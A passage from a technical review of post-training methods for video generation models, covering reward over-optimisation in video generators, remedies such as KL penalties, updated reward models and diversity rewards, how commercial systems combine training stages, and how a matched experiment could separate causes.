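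| Method | Total reward | Motion score | Prompt-match score | VBench Total Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.54 | 2.64 | 1.85 | 83.68 | – |
| FewStepGRPO | 15.89 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 83.62 | 1,633 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 16.66 | 2.68 | 1.84 | 83.70 | 1,637 |
| DMDAWM | 16.78 | 2.74 | 1.82 | 83.64 | 1,824 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 16.80 | 2.76 | 1.80 | 83.62 | 1,631 |
| DMDNFT | 17.93 | 3.06 | 1.68 | 83.38 | 1,824 |
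| FewStepOPSD | 16.26 | 2.54 | 1.91 | 83.60 | 2,623 |
| ReFL | 16.46 | 2.61 | 1.89 | 83.69 | 2,426 |

The gradient methods lost their advantage on video. Both ended below the starting reward, even though they used 1.5 times as many clips per round as the other methods. A likely cause is that, to save memory, the system decoded one latent frame at a time, without the earlier frames that the decoder normally uses, and so computed the gradient from only 21 of the 81 frames. Missing gradients for motion and prompt match can't explain the drop, because the two frame-quality scores, which did supply gradients, also fell slightly.

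DMDNFT had by far the largest reward gain, from 16.54 to 17.93, but the lowest VBench total. Frame quality accounted for 1.17 of the 1.39 points gained. The prompt-match score fell although it was part of the reward, because the frame-quality terms made up 96% of the total reward. DMDNFT's motion score was the highest of all, but its dynamic degree, which measures how many clips contain substantial motion, was the lowest, at 53.33 compared with 58.89 for MeanFlowAWM.

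Among the four methods that raised the reward, the larger the gain, the lower the VBench total and prompt-match score. Each method was run only once, and the VBench totals of the three methods other than DMDNFT differ by just 0.08 points, so the evidence for a trade-off on video comes mainly from DMDNFT. The effect was much larger in an image experiment that rewarded only correct lettering, where DMDAWM raised lettering accuracy from 0.498 to 0.936 in 200 rounds while a separate image-quality score fell from 12.86 to 5.05.

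## 2025 and 2026: when the score rises and the video gets worse

In the *FewStepRL* comparison, the method that raised the reward most also made the fewest clips with substantial motion. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, meaning that training raises a score while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A reward reduces many things people care about to one number, so very different clips can get the same score.

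### How a rare flaw takes over

Let $r(x)$ be a clip's score and $q(x)$ its quality as people would judge it. The explicit objective has its optimum at $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda=1/\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. As $\lambda$ grows, $\log\pi$ changes at the rate $r-\mathbb{E}[r]$, and therefore

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}(q,r).$$

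A variance is never negative, so the average score never falls. Quality rises only while, among the clips the model currently makes, the better ones tend to score higher. Training changes those clips, so a reward model can meet this condition on the pretrained model's clips and fail it later.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 70% of a pretrained model's clips are ordinary and score 0, 29.9% are good and score 1, and 0.1% have a flaw that the reward model scores at 2.

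| β | Average score | Good clips | Flawed clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.11 | 81.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The reward works fairly well up to $\beta=0.25$. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the flaw makes the videos worse. A check of 100 clips from the pretrained model would have missed the flaw nine times out of ten.

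### Where wrong scores come from

One cause is bias, such as the preference for slow clips that some reward models pick up from annotators. In *Growing with the Generator* (2025, later retitled *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO: When Scores Become Targets*), Li, Liang and colleagues tested VideoReward for bias towards certain subjects. They sorted 2,000 stock videos into 20 groups by subject and compared the groups' average scores, which should be similar for professional footage. The spread between groups was 55.84% of the mean for VideoReward and 3.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general vision-language model.

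This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point of VideoReward's scores. A reward model that gives nearly every video the same high score also gets a low percentage. GRPO also compares clips for a single prompt, so a fixed preference for landscapes over people would mostly cancel out, but a preference for saturated colours would not, because the generator can add saturation to any clip.

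Scores can also go wrong because training the generator makes its clips less like the examples the reward model was trained on. The reward model may have been accurate on those examples, but its training did not constrain how it scores clips unlike them.

The third cause is noise. According to a paper summarised on the site OpenTrain, too much of the randomness GRPO adds during sampling lowers the quality of the sampled clips and makes their scores less reliable. A frame scorer might score leftover grain as fine texture. If errors in the score are independent of quality, $\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ and quality still improves, only more slowly. But if grain raises the score, the error is a bias, and training will add grain.

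Noise in the reward scores matters more as the generator improves. *TeleBoost* reports that scores then cluster near the top of the reward model's range, so the differences within a group of clips are mostly error, which GRPO magnifies when it normalises the scores.

### A fixed latent reward

The most detailed record of a collapse is in *CoRe*, a September 2026 paper from Cornell, the University of Hong Kong and Johns Hopkins. The team trained a latent reward model on preference pairs, froze it, and used its gradient to train the smallest Wan 2.1 model, much as in PRFL. Without an SFT loss, the reward levelled off near 0.95 within about 20 updates. The videos were blurry by step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

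With an SFT loss, the decline was slower:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Spread of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.74 |

The last column compares the distance between neighbouring generated clips, in the reward model's features, with the same distance for clips from the dataset. The value fell by about a third, so the generated clips had become more alike. Subject consistency rose because the clips contained less motion, and a developer who tracked only the reward and subject consistency would have seen steady progress.

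The team attributes the collapse to generated clips drifting away from the data the reward model was trained on. In a run where the reward model was kept fixed, generated and dataset latents formed almost separate clusters, with only 1.3% of each clip's nearest neighbours coming from the other cluster. Latent rewards may be especially easy to exploit because the reward model scores latents directly, without decoding them into video. This reward model also uses features from the generator's own layers, so updating the generator can change those features as well as the video. The separate clusters fit the team's explanation, but a reward model with a built-in preference for still clips could also produce them by pulling the generator towards one high-scoring region.

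The paper's figures for the fixed reward are also inconsistent. Another table lists dynamic degree at 67.06 and imaging quality at 60.01 after 500 steps, so in that case imaging quality fell but motion did not. One plot of the reward with an SFT loss shows no clear rise over 2,500 updates. Quality fell in every version, but the type of decline seems to depend on the run.

A better reward model delayed the collapse. The team built four, using features from different depths of the generator, and counted the updates until dynamic degree dropped below 30. The drop took 850 updates with the best reward model and 290 with the worst. The reward models whose scores correlated more strongly with imaging quality on generated clips delayed it longer. Their ranking did not match their accuracy on held-out preference pairs, the figure that papers on reward models usually report.

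### Keeping the generator near its starting point

A KL penalty limits how far the clips can move from familiar ones. If scores lie between 0 and $R$, the optimum multiplies a clip's probability by at most $e^{R/\beta}$. In the invented example $R$ is 2, so at $\beta=1$ the flawed clips can't exceed 0.74% of the output. At $\beta=0.25$ the maximum factor is 2,981, which barely constrains them. But $\beta=1$ also holds back the good clips, which reach 53.5% of the output, compared with 81.6% at $\beta=0.25$.

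The penalty also requires an extra pass through the reference model at each trained step. The clearest evidence for using the penalty is still the IPRO experiment, where most faces became rigid without it.

An SFT loss needs no reference model, but it needs suitable videos and makes the output look more like them. In *CoRe*, adding this loss led to a decline over 1,000 steps instead of a collapse within 100. Neither method corrects the score, so both mainly delay the deterioration.

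### Updating the reward model with the generator

The remedy in *CoRe* is to keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips. Before each generator update, the scoring layers take ten steps on

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r^{+}-\hat r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of a new clip, and $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the scores of a better and a worse stored clip. With the first term alone, the reward model would learn only to tell new clips from stored ones. The second keeps it sensitive to quality. The paper calls the stored clips real videos, although they come from VideoDPO, which built its pairs from generated clips.

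Updating the reward model did not prevent the collapse by itself:

| Training | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Updated reward, absolute target, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 |
| Updated reward, absolute target, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 |
| Updated reward, relative target, step 500 | 69.44 | 65.85 | 95.88 |
| Full CoRe, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

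Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator often develop the same blind spots when they adapt to each other. The run with an absolute target seems to be an example. It kept pushing every clip towards a score of 0.9 because the updated reward model scored nearly all of them at about 0.55. With the relative target, the pushing stops once a new clip scores as high as the better stored clip for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of generator steps.

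Full CoRe adds an SFT loss and a second term that pulls the new clip's features towards those of the stored one. The extra motion comes mostly from the second term, which is closer to imitation than to following a reward because it makes the generator copy the stored clip's movement.

CoRe raised the VBench Total Score from 83.96 to 84.92 and the VBench-2.0 total from 56.3 to 58.03, using about 8 GPU-hours of compute. But the appendix lists two full CoRe runs at step 600 that average 81.0 and 81.4 over six VBench measures. Those averages are below the 84.05 in the main table and no better than the pretrained model's 81.4. CoRe's generator also received at most 300 updates, because at least 300 of the 600 steps trained only the reward model. The run with an absolute target had received 550 updates when its dynamic degree was 19.44, so CoRe hasn't yet been shown to stay stable for as long.

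*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an updated reward model to improve motion in models that animate a photograph. Two networks learn to tell real movement from generated, one using optical flow between frames and the other using points tracked through the whole clip. These networks provide only a numerical reward. The generator trains on its own clips, weighted by advantage, and on real videos with the ordinary loss.

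The table shows what the parts contribute on Stable Video Diffusion. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how far generated videos are from real ones in a neural network's feature space, and lower is better.

| Training | Appearance | Motion | VBench overall | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.68 | 85.89 | 84.41 | 395.87 |
| Short-term motion reward | 81.62 | 91.01 | 84.75 | 502.60 |
| Same noise level for both losses | 82.53 | 87.18 | 84.08 | 472.20 |
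| The same, with updated reward model | 83.06 | 87.28 | 84.47 | 451.20 |
| All parts, with long-term motion reward | 83.63 | 86.98 | 84.75 | 401.76 |

The full version and the version without safeguards have the same overall score, but FVD and appearance show clear damage in the latter. Updating the reward model repaired part of that damage. However, the full version is close to the pretrained model on most measures, so it may avoid damage partly by changing that model very little. The full version took 2.46 times as long as SFT, compared with 19.35 times for Flow-GRPO.

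*Dual-IPO* (2025) works in rounds. The generator makes new clips, a critic trained on human preferences labels them, and the generator trains on those labels with DPO or with KTO, a related method that needs only a good or bad label for each clip. The team then refines the critic before the next round, so each round requires a new batch of clips and more critic training. The paper reports gains in motion smoothness, subject consistency and aesthetic quality. The first two also rise when clips stop moving, so they are a poor test for over-optimisation.

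### Cleaner labels and ties

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to remove errors before the reward model learns them. Their annotators judge one clip at a time and mark it pass or fail on criteria such as whether bodies keep their shape. Five annotators agreed more on this task than on comparing two clips. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for single clips and 0.35 for pairs.

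Any clip that passes can then form a pair with any clip that fails, even for a different prompt. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training on such pairs leaves the scores among passing clips free. A few can get very high scores for some irrelevant feature, and GRPO then pushes the generator towards that feature. Lian and colleagues therefore add pairs of two passing clips with the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta r),$$

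where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.02 when they differ by 4.

They trained HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO on each version of the reward model. Human fidelity is a VBench-2.0 measure of anatomy, clothing and identity.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity after training | VideoReward motion score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
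| No training of the generator | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass–fail pairs only | 77.63 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With all ties | 77.78 | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| With ties between passing clips | 78.27 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| The last, with a classification loss | 78.32 | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The reward models differ by less than a point in accuracy but produce clearly different generators, which fits the finding in *CoRe* that accuracy is a poor guide to the resulting generator. Ties between two failing clips did not help, presumably because one may be much worse than the other. Ties between passing clips helped with a second reward model design too, raising human fidelity from 0.867 to 0.886.

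Most of the improvement in the table is in keeping a person's identity, which is easier when the person moves less, and the results don't include dynamic degree, a measure of motion. The method also needs many labeled clips, 250,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. It suits only qualities for which two passing clips are about equally good.

### Changing the reward as the generator improves

Self-Paced GRPO, the method in *Growing with the Generator*, addresses the problem of reward scores bunching near the maximum. It first rewards visual quality, then adds consistency over time, and finally adds how well the video matches the prompt. A general vision-language model gives all three scores, following stricter instructions at each stage. Li and colleagues write in their survey that the method reduces saturation and stabilises training.

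The weights are meant to shift when scores for the current quality are high and close together. But the index of closeness in the printed formula is zero when all clips score the same, which is the opposite of the description in the accompanying text.

The best evidence for the schedule is a comparison on the smallest Wan 2.1 model, with VideoReward as an outside judge. The prompt-match score rose from −1.91 before training to −1.08 when all three rewards applied from the start, and to −0.71 with the schedule. Visual quality fell slightly without the schedule and rose slightly with it.

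The VBench results depend more on the scorer. The total score was 79.58 before training, 79.67 with a 7-billion-parameter scorer and 80.22 with a 72-billion-parameter one. DanceGRPO with VideoReward reached 79.46, but that run differed in both reward model and schedule. On the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, the total rose from 81.46 to 82.09 while aesthetic quality dropped from 65.33 to 60.68. The method's drawbacks are the very large scorer in the training loop and the 50 training steps per stage needed to set the thresholds before the main run.

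### Rewarding variety

A generator that has found one high-scoring kind of clip has no reason to make any other. Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025), in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, reward variety directly. Their method, DPP-GRPO, gives each new item a reward for what it adds to a set:

$$\Delta=\log\det(L_{\text{new}}+I)-\log\det(L_{\text{old}}+I),$$

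where $L$ contains the similarities between all items in the set. The first item earns $\log 2$, or 0.69. An exact copy earns $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, and a second copy 0.29, while an unrelated item would again earn 0.69. A second reward keeps the items close to the user's request.

One method trains a language model to write varied versions of the user's prompt and leaves the video generator unchanged. With Wan 2.1, the estimated number of distinct clips in a set of 20 rose from 9.2 to 11.3. In a study with ten prompts, participants rated variety at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the original model. Writing the prompts added 0.58 seconds to the 85 seconds each video takes.

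This helps users who want different results, but it can't repair a generator that reward training has already narrowed. A variety reward during training could address problems like the loss of spread in the *CoRe* experiment. Kazimi and colleagues note that their objective could train a video generator directly, but they applied it to prompts instead, partly because that takes much less computation.

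### Does imitation avoid the problem?

Implicit alignment has no score in the loss to exploit, but the choice of training videos can still be biased. The damage is limited because a filter that keeps a fraction $a$ of a pool can multiply the share of any kind of clip by at most $1/a$. If one clip in a thousand has the flaw from the invented example, a filter that keeps 5% of the pool can raise its share to at most 2%. People can also check the selected clips before training starts. The limit on the share no longer holds with repeated rounds of best-of-$N$ selection.

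Fine-tuning can still lose a quality that the chosen videos have. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on about 4,000 clips from DAVIS, and the share of generated clips with substantial motion fell from 67% to 33%. DAVIS was made for following objects through video, so an excess of still footage is unlikely to explain the drop. They blame the training loss, which does not explicitly reward preserving the amount of motion. However, a model that fitted the clips perfectly would reproduce their motion anyway, so the drop must come from an imperfect fit.

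FVD meanwhile improved from 396 to 323. The same happened with the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, where a separate motion score fell from 2.96 to 1.94 while FVD improved from 285 to 151. Ye and colleagues point out that FVD responds more to the look of individual frames than to movement. A developer who chose between these models by FVD would pick the one with less motion each time, and so over-optimise a score that was never in the training loss.

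## 2025 and 2026: how complete systems combine the methods

Developers of complete systems use several of these methods in sequence. Each method starts from the model the previous one produced, so readers can't tell from a good final result which stage was responsible for it. The framework that Xue and colleagues published in April 2026 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a prompt rewriter and distillation, as many such systems do.

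### One model through four stages

Xue and colleagues first fine-tuned an internal video model to remove the most frequent severe failures, so that reinforcement learning would have a stable starting point. The paper's examples of these failures include refusals and incoherent reasoning, which are chatbot problems, so it is hard to tell what fine-tuning fixed in the video model.

Reinforcement learning then updates the generator's weights, using Flash-GRPO's single random step per prompt. The paper describes four rewards, for video aesthetics, frame aesthetics, motion and prompt match, but its experiments section lists text–image match in place of motion, so training may not have used a separate motion scorer.

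These rewards can conflict. Xue and colleagues warn that prioritizing prompt match can make clips look less natural, while prioritizing motion or aesthetics can make them follow the prompt less closely. They tuned the reward weights so that no reward would dominate, with visual quality as the main goal, but did not publish the weights.

*TeleBoost* calculates the weights instead. Let $A^{(m)}$ be the list of advantages that reward $m$ gives to the clips. The method picks non-negative weights $w_m$ that sum to 1 and minimise

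$$\Big\|\sum_m w_m A^{(m)}\Big\|^2 .$$

GRPO's normalisation gives all these lists the same length, so two different rewards always get a weight of one half each, however strongly they conflict. With more rewards, those that agree share their weight. If the two aesthetic rewards ranked clips identically and motion were unrelated to both, motion would get one half, whereas equal weights would give it a third. The weights don't depend on which reward people care about most.

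The prompt rewriter is a language model that edits the user's request and leaves the generator unchanged. Distillation then produces a fast streaming model in three steps. It starts with a few-step student that still uses all frames as context. Next, it trains a version of the model, which uses only earlier frames as context, to follow that student's denoising paths. The final step is Self Forcing.

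The paper describes the teacher for this stage as the post-trained generator in one place and as the original pretrained model in another. The difference matters because a student that matches the pretrained model would lose what reinforcement learning had added.

Human artists compared the results and marked them as better, the same or worse. Reinforcement learning improved the overall result by 31%, and the rewriter added another 20%. The paper does not define these percentages, but if 31% means wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, it corresponds to about 65 wins in 100 with no ties.

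Most of the gain was in visual quality and motion. Prompt match improved only a little, which Xue and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate reward model. They give no figures for fine-tuning or distillation, so the results don't show whether the fast model kept the improvements.

### Rewriting the prompt

A rewriter can change what users see as much as training the generator does. If it turns the request $c$ into $c'$ with probability $\rho(c'\mid c)$, the user receives clips from

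$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_{c'}\rho(c'\mid c)\,\pi(x\mid c').$$

The invented model from the first section made lively clips 20% of the time when asked for a person dancing. Suppose it makes them 60% of the time when asked for a dancer leaping across a stage. A rewriter that always replaces the first prompt with the second would triple the share of lively clips.

It could also replace the user's request with a different one that is easier to fulfil, so the reward has to compare the clip with the original prompt. Xue and colleagues do this and add rewards for aesthetics and for the format and length of the text. They also include a KL penalty, which they left out when training the generator.

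The rewriter and the generator optimise similar rewards, so both may exploit the same flaw in a scorer. But the 20% gain came from human judgements, so higher reward scores alone can't explain it.

*Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes how ByteDance trained its prompt rewriter in two steps. A 14-billion-parameter language model first learned from annotated examples to turn user prompts into dense captions like those used to train the generator. It still sometimes changed the meaning, so the team then used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites. This protects the user's intent, but because neither step scored any videos, the rewriter doesn't learn which wordings produce good clips.

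*Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) trains the prompt rewriter and the video generator together, after fine-tuning each separately. The rewriter takes the first frame and the prompt, and describes the physical events that should follow. In each iteration of joint training, it writes eight descriptions for each of 16 inputs, and the generator makes eight videos from each description, for a total of 1,024 videos. The method can then judge the rewriter by the average score of each description's eight videos, and the generator by the differences among those eight scores. But it needs eight times as many videos as a method that makes one video per description.

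### Seedance 1.0 and HunyuanVideo 1.5

Seedance 1.0 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 add a stage called continued training between pretraining and fine-tuning. It uses better clips than pretraining and more clips than fine-tuning.

| Stage | Seedance 1.0 | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Attractive, lively clips from the pretraining set; image-to-video share raised from 20% to 40% | 1 million clips each for text-to-video and image-to-video |
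| Fine-tuning | Separate models for different styles and motions, then merged | Strictly selected clips for each task |
| Explicit optimisation | Gradients from three reward models | Reinforcement learning for image-to-video; DPO, then reinforcement learning, for text-to-video |

ByteDance's three reward models score basic correctness (prompt match and stable shapes), motion, and the aesthetics of key frames. Annotators picked the best and worst clips for one quality at a time, and the best clip had to be at least as good as the worst in every other quality. This rule should exclude many of the pairs that teach a model to prefer still clips.

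ByteDance says that following the reward gradient worked better than DPO, PPO and GRPO, but gives no figures. Its evidence for the reward stage consists of sample frames and rising reward curves, but rewards can rise while the videos get worse. The team also alternated between training the generator and retraining the reward models. It says this was more stable than updating the reward model continuously, which *CoRe* later did, but gives no figures for this either.

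Tencent chose its methods based on how good the available reward models were. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* states that existing reward models could not distinguish fine differences in motion. For text-to-video, Tencent therefore had people compare clips that the fine-tuned model generated from roughly 10,000 prompts, then applied DPO to these pairs before any reinforcement learning.

For image-to-video, Tencent trained a reward model that scores prompt match, faithfulness to the starting image, visual quality and motion. To get different clips, Tencent varied both the guidance scale and the random seed, which sets the starting noise. DanceGRPO had become unstable on video when clips for one prompt started from different noise, so that instability may depend on the model or the reward.

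Tencent also applied preference training to the model that wrote captions for its pretraining data. More detailed captions tend to contain more mistakes, so the team used a form of DPO to balance detail against accuracy.

### Ratings of finished systems

Outside evidence usually concerns the finished product. Artificial Analysis runs a public arena where visitors choose between two clips, and it converts the votes into Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. A lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of

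$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}} .$$

On 10 June 2025, Seedance 1.0 led the text-to-video ranking with 1,314 points, and Google's Veo 3 Preview was second with 1,253. The 61-point difference corresponds to Seedance winning 59% of comparisons with Veo. That lead could come from pretraining, the prompt rewriter, reward training or the separate network that raises the resolution.

Runway (2025) announced Gen-4.5 on 1 December with a rating of 1,247, which put it first on the same ranking. Runway credits advances in pretraining data efficiency and post-training but doesn't say how much each contributed. Gen-4.5 led with a lower rating than Seedance had in June, which shows that ratings from different dates aren't comparable, because the competing models and the votes change.

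ByteDance has since published *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), which describes a model that generates sound and video together, and *Seedance 2.0* (2026). *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, from October 2026, still lists fine-tuning on curated data and averaging the resulting weights as common ways to improve a pretrained generator. The model's upscaling network needs only two passes after distillation.

Developers still design the sequence of stages themselves. In *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found no system that revises how its own generator is trained and validated.

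### Why the order matters

Fine-tuning usually comes before reward training. One mathematical reason for this order is that fine-tuning trains the model toward a fixed target, the distribution of the selected clips, so running it to completion after reinforcement learning would erase the effect of the rewards. Reward training with a KL penalty reweights its starting distribution by reward, so the model keeps part of what it learned from fine-tuning.

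Suppose two stages with such a penalty follow fine-tuning, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and each uses the model it starts from as its reference. The ideal result is

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x)}{\beta_2}\Big),$$

which is the same in either order. DPO has this form too, with the reward implied by people's choices. In theory, then, it makes no difference that Tencent runs DPO before reinforcement learning and *TeleBoost* runs it afterwards.

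The order of DPO and reinforcement learning affects which mistakes the preference pairs contain. *TeleBoost* takes some of its pairs from the model after reinforcement learning, so DPO can correct flaws that the rewards introduced. Tencent's pairs come from the fine-tuned model and can't contain those flaws, but they give the model human feedback on motion before any automatic scorer is used.

Distillation also has a fixed target, the teacher. Reward training can therefore come before distillation, so that the student inherits its effects, or after, when generating clips takes less compute. *Reinforcement Learning* argues for training on rewards after distillation because a student is usually no better than its teacher, and reward training can improve it beyond that level. Seedance 1.0 uses both orders. ByteDance's plan puts reward training before distillation for the main model, but the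 company sped up the network that raises video resolution before training it on rewards.

Li and colleagues describe several such sequences but cite no experiment that swaps two stages while keeping everything else the same. The case for any particular order is still based on theory and developers' experience.

### What explicit optimisation adds after fine-tuning

*TeleBoost* reports some of the most detailed measurements, with mixed results. One experiment trained fine-tuned Wan models with a reward for matching the prompt. On text-to-video, plain GRPO raised the training reward slightly, from 2.656 to 2.671, but the overall VideoReward score fell from 0.09 to −0.54. On image-to-video, training failed, and even the training reward fell from 2.67 to 2.07.

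A variant called BPGO, which gives less weight to prompts whose scores look unreliable, avoided the failure and raised the training reward on both tasks. The report says that BPGO beats the baselines on every metric, but its overall VideoReward score was lower than the baseline's on both tasks. The table labels the baselines as pretrained models, although training started from fine-tuned ones, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

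Another experiment used VideoReward to train the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. It compares DanceGRPO with ViPO, which uses a map of each clip to concentrate the correction on the places and moments that matter most visually:

| Training | Visual reward | Motion reward | Dynamic degree | VBench Total Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | 0.59 | 52.77 | 80.92 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.09 | 0.86 | 45.83 | 80.84 |
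| ViPO | 3.55 | 1.15 | 63.89 | 81.70 |

DanceGRPO improved both rewards, including the one for motion, but produced fewer clips with motion. The drop was only five of VBench's 72 clips, so it could be due to chance.

People also compared *TeleBoost*'s results with those of Wan2.2-14B. They preferred *TeleBoost* in 71.18% of comparisons that had a winner, a lead of 32.71 points when ties are included. For visual quality alone, the win rate was 58.71%, but the lead was only 4.35 points, which implies that about three quarters of those comparisons were ties. The study tested the complete method and didn't measure how much each of the three stages contributed.

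The best evidence that explicit optimisation helps after fine-tuning comes from narrower tasks such as PhysRVG's, where the reward was based on comparing the video with a known correct answer. For general quality, the 31% that Xue and colleagues reported is encouraging, but the *TeleBoost* experiments show that the same kind of training can make a model worse.

### Comparing families of methods

Li and colleagues collect published scores for four families: fine-tuning, self-training and distillation, preference and reward methods, and methods that act only during generation. They warn that the tables aren't a ranking, because the underlying studies differ in base model, model size, prompts, sampling budget and resolution. They still print the best score within each family in bold, which makes it tempting to compare the families.

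The tables also list only scores after training, so readers can't calculate how much a method improved its base model. The same base model also scores differently from one study to another. The studies in this report give the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 dynamic degrees of 52.8, 61.1, 65.5 and 68.1 before further training. This 15-point range is larger than most of the gains from training.

At least one entry also appears to be a mistake, because the seven VBench scores listed for Self-Paced GRPO match those *TeleBoost* gives for the model before training.

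Two methods in the VBench table use the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX. Prompt-A-Video trains a prompt rewriter with SFT and DPO, and Reangle-A-Video shows an existing video from new camera angles. The table's last column is the plain average of the six measures reported for both methods.

| Method | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic quality | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-A-Video | 98.3 | 54.0 | 63.9 | 79.4 |
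| Reangle-A-Video | 97.9 | 88.8 | 52.4 | 81.1 |

The two methods' average scores differ by less than two points and their smoothness scores by less than half a point, but their dynamic degree scores differ by almost 35 points. A nearly still clip can be perfectly smooth, so the smoothness score doesn't reflect the difference in motion. The comparison is also unfair, even though both methods use the same base model at the same size, because one starts from text and the other from footage that may already contain motion.

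### An experiment that would separate the causes

Li and colleagues call for comparisons under matched conditions. To separate data, objective and scale, an experiment would have to change one of them at a time:

| Cause | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Random or selected clips | Model, loss, caption style, number of updates |
| Objective | Ordinary loss on the clips, or DPO with the same clips as winners | Model, clips, captions |
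| Scale | Smaller or larger pretrained model | Pretraining data, post-training |

Combining the two options for each cause gives eight training runs, which would also show whether the causes interact, for example whether DPO helps a large model less than a small one. A further run should use as much compute for extra pretraining as post-training uses, including the compute for generating and scoring clips.

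Reinforcement learning needs a separate comparison because it uses new clips in every round. Two copies of a model could each generate the same number of clips per round, and the same reward model could score them. One copy would then train on its best clips with the ordinary loss, and the other would train on all of its clips with GRPO. Any difference in results would come from how each method uses the scores.

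All the models should generate test clips from the same prompts, with the same resolution, number of steps and guidance. The evaluation should include people and scorers that played no part in training, and report every measure separately.

It also needs far more clips than VBench uses for dynamic degree. With 72 clips and a true share of about one half, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, a study with independent samples needs about

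$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

clips per model. Several training runs per method would be necessary too, because this calculation covers only the variation between clips.

Researchers could compare data and objectives using a single open model. Scale is harder to test because released models of different sizes often differ in other ways. Isolating its effect would probably require a developer to pretrain models of two sizes on the same data.
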